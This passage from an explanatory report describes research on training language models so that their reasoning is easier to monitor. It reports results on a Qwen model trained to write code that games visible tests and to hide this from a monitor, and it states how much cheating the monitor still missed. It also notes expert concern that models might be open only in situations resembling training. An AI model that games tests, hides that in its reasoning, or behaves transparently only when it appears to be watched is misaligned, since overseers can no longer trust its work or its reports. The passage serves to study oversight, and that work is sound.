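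They tried it on a small Qwen model already trained to write code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to conceal this in its trace. The table gives results in percent.

| Training | Code that cheats | Code that works | Cheating code the monitor caught | Other code it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward alone | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
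| Reward and penalty | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all the code the model wrote to about 17%. Most of this improvement came from the model cheating less. If the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of the cheating code, the drop in cheating alone would have brought the figure down to 26%. Monitoring therefore improved less than the total suggests, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained.

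The method also repaired some of the damage that shortening does to traces. Anwar and colleagues first trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly. On a set of hard science questions, this lowered a language model's ratings of how complete and readable the traces were from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training with the new reward recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which the further training had not included, it recovered 24% of the loss. Because these ratings measure whether a reader can follow a trace to the answer, they would not reveal an influence like the professor's, which left no gap in the argument.

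AISI consulted experts on approaches of this kind for its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*. Many thought that training models to be easier to oversee could, with enough work, become a central part of oversight as written reasoning becomes less necessary. The experts disagreed about whether the effects would last in real use, because a model might learn to be open only in situations that resemble its training.
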